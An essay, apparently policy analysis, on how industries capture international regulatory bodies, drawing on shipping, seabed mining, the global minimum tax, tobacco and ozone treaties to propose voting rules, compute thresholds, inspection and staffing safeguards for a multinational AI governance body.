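Seabed mining companies can choose a sponsoring state much as shipowners choose a flag. The International Seabed Authority, which has about 170 members, controls seabed mining beyond national jurisdiction under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A company needs a member state to sponsor it, and that state must be the company's own country or one whose nationals control it, but the company can meet this rule by setting up a subsidiary in the sponsoring state. The Metals Company, based in Vancouver, holds exploration rights in the Pacific through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. The convention reserves some areas for developing countries, so these sponsors also gave the company access to seabed that Canada could not have offered.

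In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea warned against sponsoring states "of convenience" and held that developing countries have the same duty as rich ones to supervise the companies they sponsor. But supervising a deep-sea mining company takes ships, scientists and lawyers, which Nauru, with about 12,000 people, would probably struggle to provide.

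In 2021 Nauru used a clause in a 1994 agreement that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules. After that, the Authority would have to consider applications even if the rules were unfinished. A very small government, acting in the interest of the company it sponsored, had set the timetable for the whole organisation. This may also have served Nauru's own interest, since the country expected to earn money from mining and has few other sources of income.

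The voting rules also favour applicants. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a mining plan, the 36-member Council approves it unless two thirds of those voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's groups of states. One group of importing or investing countries can therefore save a plan that most members oppose.

Even so, The Metals Company didn't get what it wanted. The two years ended in July 2023 without mining rules, and around 40 countries have called for a moratorium or pause. In March 2025 the company announced that it would ask the United States for permission instead. The United States has never joined the convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. President Trump signed an order in April to speed up permits, and the company's American subsidiary applied five days later. That July, the Authority's Council asked its expert commission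 to investigate whether companies holding its contracts were breaking their obligations.

Switching to American law was unusually easy, because the minerals stay where they are and the company needs only a different government's permission. The members have one way to respond, which is to refuse the ore. The convention forbids them to recognise rights to minerals mined outside its rules, and The Metals Company had planned to process its first ore in Japan, which is a member. If Japan refused it, the company would have to find or build a plant elsewhere. Like a market-access rule, this leverage works only if the members with the plants and the customers are willing to use it.

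It isn't clear that the public would be worse off if the company succeeded, so the case is stronger evidence about exit than about capture. Opponents fear lasting damage to a part of the sea that biologists know little about, while supporters say the metals would replace mines that do more harm on land.

### The global minimum tax

In 2021, governments agreed on a minimum tax meant to make large multinational companies pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. They reached the agreement through a forum run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The tax was supposed to work even if a large country refused to take part.

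Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. The company owes another $10 million, and three governments can collect it in turn:

1. The low-tax country can charge the $10 million itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can collect the money under the "income inclusion rule".
3. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

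The last rule discourages countries from staying out, because if a government doesn't tax its own companies, other governments can collect the money instead. The United States is home to more of the world's largest companies than any other country. According to the law firm Fenwick, the country agreed to the idea but never passed matching legislation, so other countries could have used the undertaxed profits rule against American companies.

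In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed higher taxes on investors from countries that did so. They dropped the proposal in June, after the G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies. The wider forum carried out that agreement on January 5, 2026 (Mayer Brown 2026). These groups can now opt out of both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on the grounds that US law already taxes their profits enough. The accounting network RSM reports that all 147 members of the forum agreed, and that only the United States met the conditions for the exemption at that point.

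That justification has some merit, since the United States does have a minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits. But the American tax is calculated on most of those profits combined, whereas the OECD rules apply the minimum to each country separately. Under the American tax, a company that pays 25% in Germany can use some of that tax to offset what it would owe on profits in a tax haven.

American business groups had lobbied against the undertaxed profits rule. The US government had its own objection to foreign governments taxing profits that Americans had earned elsewhere, so, as with the IMO, it is hard to tell how much the lobbying added. But the US government's threat was more useful to the companies than any argument they could have made to the OECD.

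Smaller countries got concessions too. Ireland, which hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies, joined in October 2021 only after the negotiators changed the minimum rate from "at least 15%" to "15%". Ireland wanted assurance that the rate would not rise later.

The tax survived the exemption. Countries can still charge American companies domestic top-up taxes, as the law firm Weil explains, so in the example the low-tax country can still collect the $10 million. *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, by Milin and Georges, calls the result flawed but better than abandoning the tax. I think this is right, because any country can apply the surviving part on its own territory without the home state's cooperation. But a German or Japanese company now faces rules that its American competitors escape, which gives it a good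 reason to ask its own government for the same treatment.

### Tobacco

Governments went furthest to keep an industry out when they wrote the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. The multinationals Philip Morris International, British American Tobacco, Japan Tobacco and Imperial sell most of the cigarettes outside China. A state-owned company has a near monopoly in China and makes over 40% of the world's cigarettes.

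Lawsuits in the United States had forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents. In 2000 a committee led by the Swiss health official Thomas Zeltner used them to show how the companies had tried to undermine the World Health Organization's work on tobacco, partly through consultants who concealed whom they worked for. The documents are much better evidence of intent than researchers usually have. They help explain why governments accepted Article 5.3 of the treaty, which requires them to protect their health policies on tobacco "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry".

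In 2008 the members adopted guidelines for doing this. Officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulation, and should make the meetings public. Governments should refuse partnerships with the industry and keep its employees out of their delegations. They should treat state-owned tobacco companies the same way as private ones. Similar guidelines for shipping would have ruled out the Marshall Islands' delegation to the IMO.

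Members have followed the guidelines unevenly. Fooks and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, found that many governments had carried out only some of the recommendations. China has included officials from its state tobacco administration in its delegations. In the 2023 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, in which campaign groups score countries on how well they resist the industry, more countries had got worse than had improved. These groups want stricter policies, so their scores are not neutral, but few others have tried to measure this.

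Companies also looked for officials outside health ministries. In 2017 Reuters published internal documents from Philip Morris International about a campaign to weaken decisions made under the treaty. The company wanted governments to send fewer people from health ministries to the treaty's conferences and more from ministries such as trade and finance. It replied that talking to governments was a normal part of its business.

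Tobacco companies could also get around Article 5.3 through the World Trade Organization. After Australia banned logos on cigarette packets, several countries, including Honduras and the Dominican Republic, complained that the ban broke trade rules. Tobacco companies acknowledged helping some of these governments with their legal costs. Australia won, but the case didn't end until 2020, eight years after the Australian law took effect, and New Zealand delayed its own law for part of that time. The treaty had kept companies away from one set of officials, but they still had as much to gain from influencing another.

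It is unclear how much good the treaty has done. Hoffman and colleagues (2019) compared cigarette consumption before and after its adoption in 2003 and found no sign that the worldwide decline had sped up. The study evaluated the whole treaty, so it can't isolate the effect of Article 5.3. Companies might have weakened national laws further without that article, but nobody has found a convincing way to test this.

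### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, is the most successful of these treaties. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer and were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont, the largest American producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply and eventually supported the treaty. The other large producers were mostly in Western Europe, including ICI in Britain and Atochem in France.

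DuPont and its allies had opposed regulation for years, but in September 1986 they announced that they supported international limits. The Montreal Protocol, agreed a year later, required developed countries to cut CFCs by half by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still telling US senators that the science didn't justify drastic reductions. Less than three weeks later, after a panel of scientists reported new evidence of ozone loss, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

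#### Why DuPont changed sides

In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, gave much of the credit for the treaty to science and the threat of American rules. Environmentalists had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency to make it act, and the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 while Europe had not. If American companies were going to face limits anyway, a treaty would put the same limits on their European rivals.

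Others have seen a more calculating motive. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), Maxwell and Briscoe argued that DuPont expected to profit from CFC substitutes. These cost more than CFCs, so customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs, and few companies could afford to develop them. This explanation is close to Stigler's account of regulation. European negotiators suspected DuPont of the same motive at the time.

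The historian Edward Parson disagreed in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). He found that companies had largely stopped working on substitutes in the early 1980s and had nothing ready to sell when they accepted limits. In his view, the treaty caused the rapid development of substitutes.

The dates fit Parson's and Benedick's accounts better, at least for 1986. A company that had planned to profit from a ban is unlikely to have argued against drastic cuts in March 1988. But once DuPont had decided to leave the CFC business, it had good reason to want its competitors to leave too, so Maxwell and Briscoe may well be right about what came later. The public gained under either explanation, so this wasn't capture.

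American and European producers also lobbied against each other in the 1987 negotiation. European producers had spare capacity and a large market in spray cans, so they preferred a cap on new factories, which would have let them increase production. American producers had already lost most of that market and wanted limits that would affect the Europeans too. Because the two industries wanted different rules, it was easier for the American and European governments to reach a strict agreement.

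#### What the industry kept

Companies did get time and exceptions. Developed countries could use HCFCs, a group of substitutes that also damage the ozone layer, until about 2020.

Methyl bromide, a pesticide used to clean soil before planting, is the best comparison with CFCs because the treaty and the home state are the same. Developed countries were due to give it up in 2005, but American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate alternative. The United States asked for exemptions and got them for more than a third of its former use. Brian Gareau, in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), attributes this to the growers' influence and to governments giving economic harm more weight than before. Unlike DuPont, which could expect to sell a replacement for CFCs, the growers would have had to buy one for methyl bromide.

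Two features of the protocol helped it resist such pressure. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would have lost both suppliers and customers. Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts to chemicals already on the list, and the new schedule binds all members, including those who voted against it. They did this several times when scientists reported worse damage, without needing a new treaty. A fund for developing countries, created in 1990, paid much of the cost of switching.

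### Which lessons apply to AI

| Case | Where the industry is concentrated | How it reached the body | What it obtained | Design feature that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Fleets in Greece, Japan and China; flags in a few open registries | Seats in national delegations; registries | Influence on technical rules; delay of a carbon charge that part of the industry wanted | One third of votes, or half the tonnage, can block a rule |
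| Seabed mining | A few specialised companies | Small sponsoring states, then US permits | Exploration rights and a deadline, but no mining rules | Companies can choose a sponsor or go to a non-member |
| Minimum tax | The United States more than any other country | The home state's threats | Exemption from two of three ways to collect the tax | Consensus gave the US leverage, but domestic taxes survived |
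| Tobacco | Four multinationals and a Chinese state company | Trade and finance ministries; WTO complaints | Delay of some laws; uneven enforcement of Article 5.3 | The shield covers health policy only |
| Ozone | The United States and Western Europe | National governments | Slow phase-out of HCFCs; exemptions for methyl bromide | No trade with non-members; two thirds can tighten limits |

Five chosen cases can suggest how influence works, but they can't give a success rate. All five are well known, so they exclude any body that an industry captured without anyone noticing. The table also leaves out treaties that companies prevented altogether.

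The evidence partly supports Maggi and Ossa's prediction. Tobacco companies from different countries pressed in the same direction on rules about what they could sell, as the model implies, and American and European CFC producers disagreed about limits on production. But the shipping industry split by type of business more than by country, with container lines on one side and some tanker companies on the other. The AI industry might split the same way, with chip makers, cloud companies and model developers in one country disagreeing with each other more than with their foreign counterparts.

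The home state's threats carry over to AI most directly. The United States threatened other countries to delay the shipping rules and to win its exemption from the minimum tax, and it could do the same for AI companies. It would have a stronger motive, because it regards AI as a matter of national power. Full membership in the IMO did not stop the United States from threatening the other members.

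If an AI body made each company answer to the country where it is incorporated, there would be a real risk of companies choosing a friendly government. That risk would be smaller for rules on large data centres. Hendriksen's finding about technical questions also applies to AI, perhaps more strongly, because only a few companies know how the most advanced models behave before release, whereas IMO delegates can compare what shipowners tell them with what shipbuilders and certifiers say.

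The ban on trade with non-members could work for AI chips if the United States and Taiwan joined the treaty. Article 5.3 would be much harder to copy because it is based on the premise that the tobacco industry's aims and the public's can't be reconciled. That is reasonable for a product that kills a large share of its regular users, but AI has large benefits as well as risks, and regulators need information that only the companies have. Regulators could still adopt the parts of Article 5.3 about publishing records of meetings and keeping company employees out of delegations.

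The ozone treaty is the most encouraging precedent but probably the least transferable. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to replace them with another of its products. For OpenAI or Anthropic, advanced AI is nearly the whole business. A developer that believed its models were safer than its rivals' might support strict tests for everyone, much as DuPont came to support limits on CFCs. But these companies have no obvious substitute to sell if governments ban the most powerful models.

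## Designing a multinational AI body that resists one country's industry

None of these treaties is a ready template, but several researchers have drafted designs for AI. They wanted to prevent catastrophes rather than regulatory capture, so it would be unfair to expect complete defences against lobbying. But every design gives somebody power over AI companies, and the companies would try to influence whoever holds that power.

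### Three designs

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at every intellectual task) to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training any model with more than 10^24 operations, a limit that some models already exceeded in 2025. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. An executive council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would govern by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either government could veto its decisions.

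Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes his models from nuclear power and fighter jets. He describes three international institutions that could grow out of national rules:

- An international AI agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power.
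- A chip agreement would stop members from exporting large numbers of advanced chips to countries that failed the agency's checks.
- A partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies would train the most powerful models. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting the others.

He thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies than include China.

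*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which companies could train models above a compute threshold only if they passed audits. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, would set the threshold and test the models, while accredited private firms could check each company's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the company pause.

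| Design | Who decides | Who inspects | Companies' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | The United States and China, by consensus | American and Chinese inspectors; the technical body | No part in decisions; must admit inspectors |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Member states | The agency, remotely at first and later in data centres | Report chip sales; accept monitoring |
| Belfield's partnership | The US government, after consulting allies and companies | Possibly the agency | Partners who share the profits |
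| Conditional treaty | Safety institutes set the threshold and judge risks; states enforce | Safety institutes; private auditors; perhaps an international inspectorate | Undergo audits; may have to argue that their models are safe |

Under the MIRI agreement, a US government under pressure from its AI industry could not loosen the rules without China's consent, and a Chinese inspector would have no reason to be lenient with OpenAI. But the two governments could agree to approve each other's doubtful training runs, and no third country could stop them.

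Belfield's partnership would give the home state's industry the most influence. Belfield argues that the US government would want the companies to profit, partly because technology firms make up about a third of the S&P 500's value, so excluding them could damage the whole stock market. This illustrates what Lindblom called the privileged position of business. If the partnership went well, governments could absorb the remaining private projects and sell the best chips mainly or only to the partnership. In Stigler's terms, this would be a barrier to entry, though Belfield intends it to reduce racing and misuse. Allies could threaten to withhold their chips, energy and researchers, but Belfield considers a rival project without the United States very much a second-best option.

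The conditional treaty spreads decisions among more experts, but national governments employ most of them. As Scholefield and colleagues note, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. In that case, the American institute would judge the American companies. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also gave it the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That job makes it a poor choice to tell other countries whether an American model is safe.

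### Where international talks stand

Outside Europe, governments have mostly set up forums for discussing AI rather than bodies that could bind companies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research and doesn't prescribe policy. No more than two of its members may share a nationality or an employer, which is a simple protection against the influence of one country's industry.

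The United States opposes giving such bodies more power. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The Trump administration has been more willing to talk to China directly. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would hold talks by November. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where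 China writes "AI". On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

These steps resemble the early stages of Scher and colleagues' plan, which starts with declarations and communication channels and only later adds limits on training. The steps don't commit either government to restrain its companies. A channel for reporting incidents could still help against capture, because a government that hears about an accident from a foreign rival doesn't have to rely on its own companies to disclose it.

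#### Companies' calls for coordination

AI companies have asked for international rules. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA to inspect and audit the most powerful AI projects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry needed to control its pace.

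There are good reasons to be suspicious when AI companies support an international agency. If the leading companies agree to slow down, they may keep their positions while newcomers find it harder to catch up. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A company can also support a distant international agency while fighting rules that a nearby legislature is about to pass. Altman made his remark about leaving the EU in the same week that OpenAI published its call for an agency.

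The companies can reply that the burden would fall mainly on them. OpenAI's proposal would have exempted projects below a certain size, and Belfield expects compliance to cost only a small fraction of what the largest training runs cost. A danger is also no less real because a company would gain from rules against it. DuPont's rivals may have been right about its motives, but the public still needed limits on CFCs.

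Officials can learn more from the terms a company accepts than from its general support for cooperation. A company that wants protection from rivals would probably favour expensive licences and oppose limits on its own largest training runs. One mainly worried about safety should accept foreign inspectors and a limit that lets its competitors catch up. The test is imperfect because a company may refuse inspectors out of an honest concern about foreign spying.

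### Before the body exists

Companies could influence a body before it opens by shaping its mandate. A mandate to make AI "safe and beneficial" would leave nearly everything to later negotiation. If the mandate were instead to prevent unapproved training above a stated limit, outsiders could see when the body had failed. Carpenter and Moss's test requires a public interest specific enough for people to check, which a narrow mandate would supply. But a narrow mandate would be less flexible. Scher and colleagues use a broad definition of AI because researchers might otherwise switch to methods that the agreement didn't cover.

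A body that must both promote and regulate AI has a conflict of interest. Belfield wants his agency to have both jobs because the promise of access to AI would attract countries without large AI companies. The US Atomic Energy Commission also had both jobs, until critics complained that it was too close to the nuclear industry and Congress split it up in 1974. An AI body could put its development work in a separate organisation with its own budget and director, though the main body would then have less to offer countries in return for accepting inspections.

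The mandate should also let members adopt stricter national rules, so that an industry could not use the treaty to preempt them. The drawback is that companies would still face different rules in different countries.

Companies can also fight ratification. An industry that persuades 34 US senators can keep the United States out of a treaty. The president could make an executive agreement without the Senate, but a later president could drop it, also without the Senate. An ordinary law to carry out the agreement would be safer, because only Congress could repeal it. Passing one takes majorities in both chambers and, in practice, 60 Senate votes for most such laws, which is still fewer than the 67 for a treaty.

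Negotiators also have to decide who must join before the treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries. It still isn't in force 30 years after it opened for signature, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it. An AI treaty that required both of them would give each country's industry a way to block it. A treaty that could take effect without them would avoid this problem but cover little of the world's compute.

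Taiwan poses a different problem, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. A similar arrangement could cover its chip factories.

### Delegates and staff

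The shipping agency's experience suggests that an AI body should bar employees of regulated companies from government seats. Article III of the MIRI agreement names the two governments on the council but doesn't restrict whom they may send. This is a practical concern, since Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended Trump's first two summits of 2026 with China's president, Xi Jinping, according to the Straits Times. Although his presence doesn't show that he influenced the AI talks, few people have more to gain from their outcome.

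A stronger rule would bar delegates whom a regulated company had paid in the previous two years, and require governments to publish their delegates' employers and investments. The ban would hurt small countries most, because they may have no other experts. The body could pay for independent advisers for several small countries to share, but somebody would have to choose them.

Staff are harder to separate from the industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, and quote an Amazon executive who would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to build a leading model. A body that refused to hire from companies would have trouble understanding what it was inspecting. Company stock makes up much of the pay at AI companies, so the body could instead hire from them but require recruits to sell their shares. It could also bar recruits from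 returning to the industry for a year or two. Both rules would put off good candidates, as would strict security. Belfield expects that working in cramped, windowless rooms without personal devices would severely affect recruitment.

The head of the body also needs protection from governments. In 2002 the United States got the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, after threatening to withhold its contribution, which was over a fifth of the budget. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Under the MIRI agreement the council would appoint the director-general for four years and could renew the term once. Because the council works by consensus, either government could block the renewal, so a director-general who wanted a second term would have to keep both governments happy. A single seven-year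 term would remove that pressure, but a poor director-general could stay in office longer.

### Thresholds and inspections

A compute threshold decides which companies the rules cover. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. A limit of 10^24 would forbid anyone to train either model again, while a limit of 10^25 would allow both. American and Chinese developers would therefore have the same reason to ask for the higher limit.

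Companies could also benefit if the body did nothing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a model that once needed 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train would need only 10^24. A company that wanted a looser rule would only have to stop the members from updating the existing one. The MIRI agreement restricts research into better methods to slow this trend, and lets the director-general change a threshold for 30 days in an emergency. After that, either government can let the change lapse.

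A better safeguard would make the limit fall automatically, for example to a third of its previous level each year, unless members voted to keep it. Companies would then have to win a vote to loosen the rule in practice, rather than block one. If progress slowed, the schedule might make harmless training illegal. To reduce this risk, the body could publish its evidence each year and let members suspend the next cut by a large majority.

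Exceptions need similar care. The MIRI agreement lets the technical body allow larger training runs for self-driving cars, medicine and other activities that the director-general considers safe. These exceptions could do a lot of good, but a company could try to get one by describing a general-purpose model as a medical one. Publishing each exception, with the company's name and the reasons for granting it, would make such a false description harder to hide.

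The body must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers think tests should give officials convincing evidence that a model is dangerous before they intervene, while others think the developer should show that it is safe. The second approach is a better defence against companies that withhold information, because doing so would no longer help them. But evaluators can't yet certify that a model is safe, so a strict version would amount to a ban.

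#### Who can refuse an inspection

Inspections can expose trade secrets, which gives companies a respectable reason to oppose them. Belfield writes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft inspection rules in 2001, although its government also doubted that the inspections would catch cheats.

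Some methods reveal less than a full inspection would. In one that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a calculation to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't return the result in time, it may be in use for a training run that the company hasn't reported. The auditor learns nothing else about the work. Inspectors might then need to visit only to check for tampering with the equipment. Engineers would still have to develop and test such methods, and companies could use that need as an excuse for delay, much as they did with chip tracking.

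The voting rule for inspections matters just as much. The MIRI agreement requires consensus on the council before a surprise inspection, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. An AI body could copy that rule and fine members for frivolous requests. These changes might not be enough, because no country has ever asked for a surprise inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, perhaps for fear of retaliation. As a partial substitute for surprise inspections, the MIRI agreement gives the American and Chinese governments all the technical body's information and lets them investigate with their own intelligence agencies.

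### Money, amendment and withdrawal

A body that depends on a few governments for money can't easily offend them. In the MIRI agreement, the members of the executive council pay the regular budget, so at first the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI to regulate, would also fund the regulator. Limiting each member's contribution to 20% of the budget would reduce this danger, but it would mean asking countries with little AI to help pay for inspecting American and Chinese data centres.

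A 0.1% fee on chip sales could raise $300 million in a year if companies sold $300 billion of advanced chips. But the body would then lose money whenever it restricted chips, as the US government does when it takes a share of Nvidia's sales to China. A reserve large enough to cover two years of work would be less risky and would protect the body from a sudden threat to its funding, but it would be expensive to build up.

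The rules for amending the treaty should account for the risk of capture. The MIRI agreement lets the executive council change the treaty by consensus, while other members can only make recommendations. The American and Chinese industries would therefore have just two governments to persuade. Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. This is right as long as one of the two governments wants to keep the agreement strict, but consensus doesn't help when both industries want the same change. Requiring two thirds of all members to approve any loosening would add a safeguard, though it would also slow corrections when a rule was too strict.

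Withdrawal is the hardest problem, because a government that loses a vote can leave. The MIRI agreement requires a year's notice and makes the departing country give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, military force against a country that was trying to build superintelligence. These penalties might work against a small country, but few governments would try to use them against the United States.

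Scher and colleagues mention other ways to make leaving harder, such as hardware locks that several countries must keep renewing, or switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. If these measures worked, a US president could not free American companies from the rules just by withdrawing. But hackers might also find the switches, and any government would be reluctant to let a rival turn off computers its economy depended on.

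### A seat for companies

Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty keeps the industry at a distance, which would be difficult for a body that needs AI companies' knowledge. The International Labour Organization instead includes employers in its decisions. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to its annual conference, and each delegate votes separately. Everyone can see what the employers want, and the workers' delegates can oppose them.

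Giving companies an open seat can make their influence visible. Without one, they may work through a friendly government, and the other members won't know whose argument they are hearing. But in a body that seats employers and workers, both groups have organisations that can choose a representative. No equivalent organisation represents everyone an AI accident might harm, so a similar arrangement for AI would probably give companies a stronger voice than the public.

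A better design would let companies take part without voting. They would submit evidence, answer questions and attend technical meetings, but stay out of the room when members made decisions. The body would publish their submissions after removing trade secrets, and pay critics and independent engineers to attend the same meetings. It should also invite chip makers, cloud companies and developers of freely downloadable models, because rivals can correct some of the leading developers' claims. Publication would make companies less frank, so inspectors would need a confidential channel for security problems.

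### One captured government among twelve

Suppose 12 countries with one vote each want to tighten a limit on training, and one of the governments does whatever its AI industry wants.

| Voting rule | Votes needed to tighten | Governments needed to block |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unanimity | 12 | 1 |
| Two thirds | 8 | 5 |
| Simple majority | 7 | 6 |

If a body of 12 governments requires unanimity, one captured government can block a change alone, but under a two-thirds rule it needs four others. The difference is large even if capture is fairly rare. If each government independently had a 10% chance of being captured, the chance of at least one being captured would be 72%, but the chance of at least five would be only 0.4%.

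Those chances are too optimistic for AI, because governments would not be captured independently. Developers in several countries might want the same looser limit. A powerful home state could also threaten the others, as the United States did over the shipping charge, and it would need to win over only four of them. A two-thirds rule helps most against an industry that other countries' industries don't support.

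#### Votes weighted by compute

Countries with large AI industries may refuse to join on equal terms. Belfield considers equal votes and votes that depend partly on financial contributions for his US-led partnership, but thinks the US government would fear being outvoted. A wider body might try to reassure the US by giving countries with more compute more votes.

The country shares given earlier, from May 2025, put about 75% of the performance of the world's AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China. They don't cover every cluster, but they are good enough for an example. Suppose the other ten members have 1% each and the body needs two thirds of the votes:

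| How the body counts votes | United States | China | Each other member | What the United States can do alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Equally | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | Neither pass nor block |
| Half equally, half by compute | 41.7% | 11.7% | 4.7% | Block |
| By compute | 75% | 15% | 1% | Pass or block |

Weighting votes by compute would restore the American veto and also let the United States pass any rule by itself, even if all 11 other members objected. Counting compute by ownership instead of location would hardly help, because American companies also own most of it. To remove the American veto, the body would have to base less than 37.5% of the votes on compute.

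A small share of the votes can also be enough for a veto if the required majority is high. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, which is enough to block the most important decisions because they need 85%. An AI body could avoid this by copying the EU Council's rule that blocking most laws takes at least four governments. The United States would then need three allies to block a decision, however many votes it had.

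None of these rules can make a powerful country obey. If the other members often outvote the United States, it may leave, and most of the compute would then be outside the body's oversight. The voting rule therefore has to give the United States enough influence that it stays, but not so much that its industry controls the body's decisions. Members might accept an American veto over changes to the treaty's purpose but not over inspections or the yearly threshold.

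The default outcome without a vote may matter more than the voting rule. Under a unanimity rule, one captured government can block updates to a fixed threshold, which becomes looser as methods improve. If the threshold instead falls automatically, the same rule would let one independent government prevent the others from suspending the cut.

### What national governments would still have to do

A multinational body can't fix a national government that doesn't understand AI or won't enforce its own laws. Measures that help a government resist capture at home might also make it a more reliable treaty member.

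Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, finding independent funding for people who work on AI policy, and requiring more disclosure from companies and officials. These remedies match the channels of influence that most worried their experts. A government with its own engineers can check a company's claim that a test is impossible. A university with public funding has less reason to fear losing a company's grant. Disclosure of meetings and draft wording would help investigators show how companies influenced officials.

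Competitive pay, public research funding and disclosure all have limits. Governments would struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and publicly funded researchers may avoid criticising the agency that supports them. Disclosure works only if someone reads what companies and officials publish, and civil society groups have few people to do it.

#### Several regulators

A government could also divide the work among several regulators, so that a company would have to influence all of them. Suppose a company has an independent one-in-three chance of capturing each regulator. If three regulators must all approve a model, the company has only a 4% chance of capturing all three. But if the company may choose which of the three supervises it, it needs to capture only one, and it has a 70% chance of capturing at least one.

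American banking shows the danger of letting companies choose their regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, changed its legal status to come under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the lenders it regulated. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. Countrywide's mortgages would have caused trouble under another regulator too, but the case is still a strong argument against letting an AI company pick its supervisor.

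Requiring approval from several regulators would cost more, and companies might receive conflicting orders. It would also let a captured regulator delay a rival's product. The extra cost makes more sense for the few most powerful models than for every AI product.

#### Licensed private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Private bodies could pay staff more than a government agency and change their standards faster. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss accredited private auditors and cite an argument by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark that competition between auditors would encourage better methods.

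The main objection is that a company will prefer an easy regulator if it can choose and pay one. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide unusually good evidence about this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with pollution audits there. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

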